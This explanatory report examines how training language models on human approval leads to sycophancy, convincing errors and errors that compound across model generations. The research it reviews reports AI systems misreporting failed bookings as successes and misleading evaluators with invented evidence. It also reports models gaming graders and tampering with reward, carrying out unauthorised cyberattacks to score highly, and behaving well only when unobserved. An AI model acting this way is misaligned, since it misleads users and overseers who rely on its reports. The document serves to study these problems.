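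The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model had. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A program that detects agreement will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing a claim through selective emphasis. The team has not tested this penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

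### Agreement that comes before preference training

The theory assumes that the starting model tends to agree but does not explain why. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this tendency in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, for a total of nine comparisons.

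Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they would after preference training. On a test of social sycophancy, this imitation stage raised scores from 41–53% to about 75–84%. Preference training then increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one case, the biggest rise came later still, when a stage that used verifiable rewards raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

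This is strong evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is consistent with the covariance formula, which allows training to increase or decrease agreement. Approval may still have contributed by shaping the example answers. OpenAI, for example, says it trains on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models", and an existing model's way of responding may come from training on earlier ratings.

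### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The release finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

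The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written rules for model behaviour discourage it, but no test before the launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

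These facts about the update and the launch are well established because OpenAI was describing its own decisions, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the problem in combination with the others. The company also believed, but did not show, that the main reward signal had been weakened and that thumbs ratings had amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement reports that the company retrained the model without the thumbs ratings while keeping everything else the same, which would show how much the ratings mattered.

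The covariance formula does show how such a shift could happen without any change in users' tastes. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point above agreement, and thumbs ratings score agreement one point above corrections. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 40%, agreement leads by 0.2. For a model that starts at 20% agreement and trains at λ = 4, the first mixture gives 5% agreement and the second gives 36%. (These weights are only an illustration.)

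OpenAI's first statement gave another part of the explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is pleasant in one reply may become tiresome or harmful after fifty, and a thumbs-up on the first reply doesn't reflect that.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let volunteers try some models early, and to publish known limitations with its updates. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

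### How flattery affects ratings and conduct

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most sycophantic.

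These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. The median model took a side in only 885 of the 3,027 cases, so the 87% applies to fewer than a third of its replies.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all the selected posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In a third set, which described harmful acts such as lying or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the user 47% of the time.

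The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot's sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

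| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The figures compare average ratings on a seven-point scale after sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic ones.

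Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling participants that a reply came from an AI significantly changed their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. So making the chatbot sound more neutral would probably not solve the problem. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect.

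The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply or group without advice, so they can't show how much flattery made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them more willing to apologise. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more reassuring findings in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included a group without a chatbot. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some then talked to a chatbot, which on average offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, these people ended up less attached to their leanings than those who hadn't talked to it, probably because the chatbot gave them enough new information to outweigh its bias.

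Conlon and Schwardmann also told one version of the chatbot to be more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. The difference in subject between the two experiments may also matter, since people probably want an ally more when they describe a quarrel with a friend than when they choose an investment. If so, the reward for agreement in an approval loop depends heavily on what users talk about.

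### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

OpenAI's models have become less prone to open flattery. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which a simulated user held 20-turn conversations with each model. In ChatGPT, the average intensity of praise and sycophancy fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. Anthropic has also claimed progress, describing its December 2025 models as "the least sycophantic of any to date" (Associated Press, 2026).

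Other comparisons show no steady decline in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0, which was not significantly different from the generation 2.0 score. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

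Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on disputes from the same Reddit forum. They sent each prompt through both the consumer app and the developer interface, which 96% of 113 earlier studies had mainly used. The apps were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high, enough to raise a 50% rate to 88%.

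DeepSeek was an exception on one measure. The researchers presented each dispute from both sides in turn and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through the developer interface. Companies give their apps extra instructions and features, which may explain such differences. A model that looks honest in a laboratory test may behave differently for the users whose clicks train its successor.

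*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with a simulated user who puts pressure on them over five messages, for example by insisting that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A judge model then separately scores whether the chatbot gave way without good reason and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. The chatbot also fails if it refuses to change its mind when the user produces real evidence.

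Under this sustained pressure, the eight widely used models in the test tended to give way to the user. The test doesn't measure how often they flatter people in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed, and a single faulty clause in a reply counts as a failure. But it does show that developers had not solved the problem in 2026, more than a year after the GPT-4o incident.

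No single number can show how much the problem has shrunk, because the tests measure different behaviour. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on a test of social sycophancy. A model may stop calling every idea brilliant but still tell each side of a quarrel that it is right.

A model can also score low on sycophancy but have a new fault. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell, but the models became colder and more dismissive. If a user says that friends humiliated him for believing the earth is flat, a good reply tells him that the earth is round and also acknowledges the humiliation. A developer who penalised every sign of sympathy as sycophancy would train the model to leave out that acknowledgement.

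## Convincing errors and the manipulation of evaluators

An evaluator who dislikes flattery and wants the truth can still approve a wrong answer, because checking it would take more time or knowledge than she has. Suppose the repaired program still fails on amounts that contain commas, but the bookkeeper tests it on only two invoices, neither of which has one. Both totals are right, so she approves the program. Training on verdicts like hers makes the model more likely to write programs that pass inspection, including some that don't work.

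### Selection without intent

An evaluator who approves every program she finds no fault in would give a score of 1 to correct programs and programs with hidden faults, and 0 to programs with visible faults. The table applies the formula for the ideal policy, with pressure λ = 3, to an easy task that the starting model gets right half the time and a hard one that it gets right 5% of the time.

| | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
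|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 81% | 5% | 26% |
| Hidden fault | 10% | 16% | 10% | 52% |
| Visible fault | 40% | 3% | 85% | 22% |
| Approved | 60% | 97% | 15% | 78% |
| Share of faulty programs that she approves | 20% | 83% | 11% | 70% |

Training improves correctness on both tasks, but on the hard one two-thirds of the approved programs are faulty. Correct programs and hidden faults gain by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. If c is the starting share of correct outputs and h the starting share of hidden errors, correctness can't rise above

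c ÷ (c + h)

however hard training pushes. The limit is 83% for the easy task and 33% for the hard one. If the faulty outputs are also the more persuasive ones, like the line-skipping fix with its smooth explanation, correctness can fall.

The last row of the table is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. On the easy task, the evaluator catches 80% of faulty programs before training and only 17% afterwards, though she is just as careful. Other numbers would give the same pattern, because the average score rises with the pressure, both overall and among wrong outputs. If the score is an evaluator's chance of approving, the wrong outputs that remain become more convincing on average, unless they were all equally convincing at the start.

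A model can mislead evaluators without intending to deceive them. Evaluators penalize the faults they can see, so training removes those and leaves the others, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

### Reading and programming against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models had 7 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. They trained it separately against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on earlier human judgements of such arguments.

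For the programming task, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators often relied on their own simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of each problem's roughly 34 tests. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

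The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
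|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The readers with an error rate of 58.5% would have done better by guessing between the two answers, which would be wrong half the time. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which is too many for the increase to be explained by a few gullible people.

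After training, the reading model's wrong arguments were more consistent and relied on invented evidence that looked authoritative. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed all of an evaluator's tests. When the team rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the convincing errors.

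### What the reading model could not read

The flaw was larger than Wen and colleagues had described. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model no passage at all. When the three reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could still learn to argue for an answer even though it could not learn which one was right.

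They then repaired the setting that used Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that can take in longer texts, supplied the full passages and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full passages accounts for much of the gain. Even with shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

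The programming result is less doubtful. The cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics didn't rerun this part, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues reply in a longer version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They point out that popular training software often truncates text, and that smaller companies may do the same because they lack computing power. They also say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to read it. That is a reasonable justification for hiding it from the reward model, but not for hiding most of it from the model that has to answer.

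The cuts turned an easy task into a hard one, in the terms of the earlier table. The reading experiment shows what training on approval does when the model can't find the answer and the reward can't detect an error. The rerun suggests that a model able to find the right answer will mostly learn to give it. However, the critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so the errors that remained at 72% accuracy may still have become harder to spot.

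A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar combination. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements that create a false impression. These counts don't measure how many people the language misled.

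### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, but a user's messages may reveal what that user will approve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risk that a model will use such clues to manipulate people, using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

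In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and the simulated users rated them on a ten-point scale. The team labelled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. It trained the model directly on these labels and repeated the process with new conversations. The four settings had about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model came to do |
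|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking, using a tool that always fails | Replies that don't mention the failure | Report a success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

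The therapy and political settings produced extreme sycophancy. The booking setting is closer to the bookkeeper's problem, because the user can't see the tool fail. In all four settings, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people seeking help would not reward harmful encouragement, so the team changed the therapy setting to have most simulated users reward good advice and only a small share reward harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the rest properly.

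The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why a small minority is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so the majority's ratings don't affect the best-scoring reply to someone whose messages show they are different. The minority only has to supply enough examples for training to pick up the difference. Keeping only extreme ratings could make this easier. If the thumbs-up examples are the top-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations and the vulnerable 2% gave the highest ratings of all, their conversations could make up nearly a third of those examples.

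Standard tests would have missed the problem. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they matched the original model's scores. The benchmark prompts don't resemble messages from the people the model had learned to treat differently.

The team tried to prevent the harm by mixing existing safety data into the training examples. This helped little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the examples, but it improved the benchmark scores, which made a harmful model look safer.

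Filtering worked better, but unevenly. Before training, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from reporting false successes, but the model then steered users away from booking, which the filter tended to miss. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline ones that the filter let through. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently earn better ratings, training can make the model much more indulgent than any reply in the data.

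Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, although its training had never included written reasoning. A developer who checked the reasoning for an admission of bad intent would rarely have found one.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

These experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, and they chose all four settings because they expected problems there. They argue that the results matter as long as a few real people give feedback of this kind. This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not reward harm. But it doesn't establish how many such people there are, or whether they would rate conversations at all, given that Meta's users left a heart on about one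 message in a thousand.

The simulation also left out the other rewards commercial developers use, which could penalise the same replies. Those rewards can fail, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o in 2025. So far, the faults that companies have traced to real users' clicks are flattery and needless goodbyes, which are much milder than what the simulations produced. The experiments show that an ordinary training method can single out a small group and harm it, but they can't show how often this happens in products.

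Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critique accepts that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people. It questions only whether there is good evidence for the same effect with paid annotators.

### From pleasing a grader to worse conduct

A model that learns one dishonest way to earn reward might pick up others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their settings often carried over to another. In the same year, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues, tested whether models would progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the models did so only very rarely, and after a carefully designed sequence of training tasks.

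Tests on newer models mostly use programming tasks with exploitable checks. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Neither showed broad misalignment on the main test, which looks for harmful attitudes in unrelated conversations, but both became more deceptive. Anthropic reported a stronger effect that year. Models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage work and fake good behaviour.

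Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got open models to cheat reliably, but wider misconduct varied from run to run. One small model framed a human colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average across all six tests was below 13%. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that misconduct clearly spread beyond cheating in Llama 3.3 70B. But Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b to cheat in many ways and saw essentially no wider misconduct.

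Part of the disagreement may come from what a model associates with cheating. When Jose and Stastny told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's team and Golechha and colleagues had introduced their models to the cheats in advance, through prompts or invented documents. Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover the cheats, and they suspect that advance material may lead a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character. But when they told a model that cheating was evil while rewarding it for cheating, the cheating still did not spread to other misconduct, which counts somewhat against this idea.

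There is stronger evidence that models learn to follow whatever they think the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. Copies from later in training followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones. How honest a late copy was also depended heavily on whether its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task by any means.

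In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get a high score and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When there was no sign of a grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, so it could easily have passed ordinary safety tests.

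Some apparent misconduct may be an attempt to win approval. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that models sometimes misbehave in safety tests because researchers seem to hope for that result. Models they trained to be more sycophantic reacted more strongly to signs of a test. However, their methods could not distinguish this explanation from deliberate scheming.

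In most of these later experiments, the model learned to satisfy a program or an automated grader. The experiments show that rewarding a model for passing a flawed check can teach it to do whatever satisfies the check. It is still an inference that people's thumbs-up clicks have the same effect, and the closest test of it is the 2024 work with simulated users.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The limit c ÷ (c + h) roughly identifies exposed tasks. If an evaluator catches a share k of the starting model's wrong outputs, hidden errors make up a share h = (1 − c) × (1 − k) of all its outputs. The table shows the highest correctness that training on her approval can reach.

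| Starting model is right | She catches 20% of errors | She catches 60% | She catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% of the time | 56% | 71% | 95% |
| 10% of the time | 12% | 22% | 69% |

Weak checking does little damage on tasks the model nearly always gets right. The vulnerable tasks are those where the model usually fails and the evaluator seldom notices. Developers may be especially keen to train on these tasks because the model has the most to learn there.

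Bad advice about a pension or a diet may take years to prove wrong, but the user gives it a thumbs-up within a minute. Any method that collects approval at the end of a conversation will miss such errors, however expert the user.

In other cases, careful checking is too expensive. An ordinary reader takes about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes, a limit in line with earlier studies. More time would have helped those readers, but a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of judgments has to pay for every extra minute.

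More time doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the necessary knowledge. A patient can reread a treatment plan all evening without noticing a dangerous omission, and may need a doctor or other help to judge the plan.

Some errors are hard to see only because the product hides them. The simulated customers approved false reports of a booking because they never saw the tool's error message, which they could have read in seconds. The same problem arises when an AI agent works for hours and the user rates only its final summary. An agent that skipped a step can earn the same approval as one that completed it, unless the user opens the record of what the agent did.

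## How rewarded habits persist across model generations

An error that people approve can persist in later models. If the developer selects approved outputs as training data, which researchers call curation, the next model learns to imitate them, including their errors. Its own approved outputs then train the model after it.

### Fifty rounds of the same verdicts

Suppose a model answers 49% of bookkeeping requests correctly. Another 50% of its answers are plain errors, such as programs that crash, and 1% are convincing errors, such as a program that runs but leaves out some invoices. Evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the plain errors and 90% of the convincing errors, which come with smoother explanations. The developer then trains a new model to reproduce the mix of approved answers.

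Out of 1,000 answers from the first model, evaluators approve 392 correct answers, 100 plain errors and 9 convincing errors, or 501 in all. The new model is therefore correct 392 ÷ 501 = 78% of the time. Every later round follows the same rule:

new share = old share × approval rate ÷ average approval rate

| Round | Correct | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
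| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 68% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 77% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.4% | 3% | 80% |
| 10 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| 33 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 89% |

In the first four rounds, the loop removes nearly all the plain errors, and correctness peaks at about 96%. After that, almost all the remaining errors are convincing ones. The ratio of convincing errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 every round. It starts at 1 to 49, and 1.125³³ is about 49, so the two are equally common about 33 rounds from the start.

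Approval keeps rising, just as the average score rose with the pressure λ. Between rounds 4 and 33, approval rises by five percentage points while correctness falls by 46. A developer who tracked only approval would see slow progress throughout.

The decline depends on convincing errors getting slightly more approval than correct answers. If both were approved equally, correctness would level off at c ÷ (c + h), which is 98% here.

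The example assumes that evaluators never change, that each model reproduces the approved mix exactly, and that no other data comes in. It also leaves out generalisation, since a real model that learns to write better programs may make fewer errors of both kinds. Few developers would train 33 generations on nothing but approved outputs. The number of rounds is therefore only an illustration. Real training is more likely to follow the same order of events, with fast improvement while evaluators remove the errors they can see, then a slow decline that isn't reflected in their verdicts.

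### Fresh data and corrected verdicts

Suppose the developer adds expert-checked answers, which make up a share f of the training data in every round. These dilute the convincing errors, whose share settles in the long run at 1 − 9f, or at zero if that is negative. With 5% checked answers, the model still ends up wrong 55% of the time. With 10%, it is wrong 10% of the time, and above 11% the convincing errors die out. The threshold is this low because convincing errors have only a small advantage in approval.

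Adding fresh, unchecked data to each training round keeps convincing errors rare, but it also brings back plain errors that evaluators had removed. If half of each round's data has the original mix of 49% correct answers, 50% plain errors and 1% convincing errors, the model settles at 68% correct answers, 30% plain errors and 2% convincing errors.

The developer could instead correct the verdicts. Suppose that after round 33, evaluators learn to recognise convincing errors and approve only 20% of them. Correctness rises from 50% to 80% in one round, reversing about 12 rounds of decline caused by bad verdicts. It reaches 94% after two rounds and 98% after three.

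This recovery needs some correct answers. By round 100, only about one answer in 2,700 would be correct. If the developer then drew 1,000 answers, there would be a 69% chance that none was correct, in which case someone would have to supply one from outside the loop.

### The theorem behind the example

People already curate training data without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on pictures chosen this way.

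In their setting, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, gives the chance of each pick:

P(pick output i) = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all K outputs

When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^score and divides by the average of e^score. The bookkeeping example follows the same rule, with approval rates in place of e^score. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. A developer who only copies popular outputs is therefore optimising for approval even without a reward model, and the equivalent KL penalty weakens with every round.

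Their main result is that the average of e^score climbs to the highest value the starting model could produce, while its variance shrinks to zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Each round raises the average of e^score by at least (K − 1)/K × variance ÷ maximum, so it rises whenever outputs differ in score.
2. The share of outputs close to the maximum never falls. If the average is still well below the maximum, the variance therefore can't be tiny, and the average must rise by at least some fixed amount.
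3. The average can't exceed the maximum, so it can make only finitely many such rises before it gets close. The variances of all rounds together can't exceed a fixed total, so they must shrink to zero.

Under the theorem, differences in score disappear, but some variety can remain. If several outputs tie for the highest score and the starting model has some chance of producing each one, they all persist in their original proportions. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, and typicality bias would break many of them in favour of familiar wording.

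The assumptions are strong: scores stay fixed and have an upper limit, each model can represent any distribution, and training perfectly reproduces the selected outputs. "Highest" means the highest among outputs the starting model could already produce, because this kind of curation only changes how likely those outputs are.

Ferbach and colleagues show that if every round also includes real data from a fixed reference distribution, the average of e^score stays above its starting level but need not reach the maximum. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from that distribution, provided curated outputs make up a small enough part of the data. If users choose between two outputs and a third of the data is curated, no output can become more than twice as likely as it was in the reference data. If users choose among four, as on Midjourney, a limit is guaranteed only if curated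 outputs make up less than a quarter of the data.

The team illustrated the theorem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated users kept 2,500 of them for training. When the score was an image classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes.

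A second experiment scored pictures by how confident the classifier was in its answer, whatever the class. The classes still became more and more unequal because some are easier for the classifier to recognise, even though nobody had asked for more of those. When the researchers gave real pictures two-thirds of the weight in training, the classes stayed about equally common, and the average score rose before levelling off.

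These experiments used a program as the evaluator and measured how highly it scored the pictures. They confirm that curation amplifies whatever the evaluator scores highly, but they do not show that people's choices on real platforms have already made later models' output less varied.

### Mistaken evaluators

The theorem has no separate notion of truth, so it can't show whether the favoured outputs are correct. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its model estimates some unknown numbers from data, generates new data from that estimate, and retrains on the data points that a verifier accepts. The verifier, which may be a person or another model, accepts points that roughly agree with its own estimate of the numbers, which may be wrong.

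Filtering can improve the estimate at first by removing some of the random error that comes from having little real data, but over many rounds the estimate converges to the verifier's belief. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, the first estimate is 7, and each round halves the remaining gap to 11. The estimates are then 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, so the third is correct and later ones move away from the true value. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

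Yi and colleagues proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical model, and then tried the procedure on more complex models. They trained one on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, keeping the 10% of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. Its FID, a measure of distance from real images where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly, an effect known as model collapse. The verifier itself had been trained on the 60,000 real images, which makes the success less surprising. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined.

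A small language model that summarised news articles also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. The filter kept the 12.5% of the model's summaries with the highest ROUGE scores against human-written ones, and the final test also used ROUGE. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to meet the filter's standard, but not that readers would find the summaries better.

### Hostile and divided evaluators

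Some people may deliberately misreport which outputs they prefer. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick unpopular outputs on a rival's platform. They prove that the rival's model keeps improving by honest users' standards if the attackers' preferences correlate positively with those of honest users, but this guarantee does not hold if the correlation is negative.

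A minority of attackers can outweigh an honest majority if their preference is stronger. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often. Honest users make 80% of the picks and choose the first style 60% of the time, while attackers make the other 20% and choose the second style 95% of the time. The first style then gets 48% + 1% = 49% of all picks, and its share of the model's output begins to fall.

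Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes from airplanes down to trucks. Reversing a carefully chosen 20% of the users' judgments made the model produce mostly images from classes near the bottom of the ranking. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, and the model still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars, though results varied widely between runs.

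The damage built up over time. On a scale where equally common classes would average 5.5, one round of honest picks raised the score to 6.4, while the attacks held it between 5.5 and 5.6. One round of attack therefore mostly cancelled the improvement, and the score fell further in later rounds. Real pictures pulled the model back towards the original class proportions but not towards what users wanted. The attackers in these simulations knew users' preferences and could count on a set share of their reversals getting through, which a real competitor might not manage.

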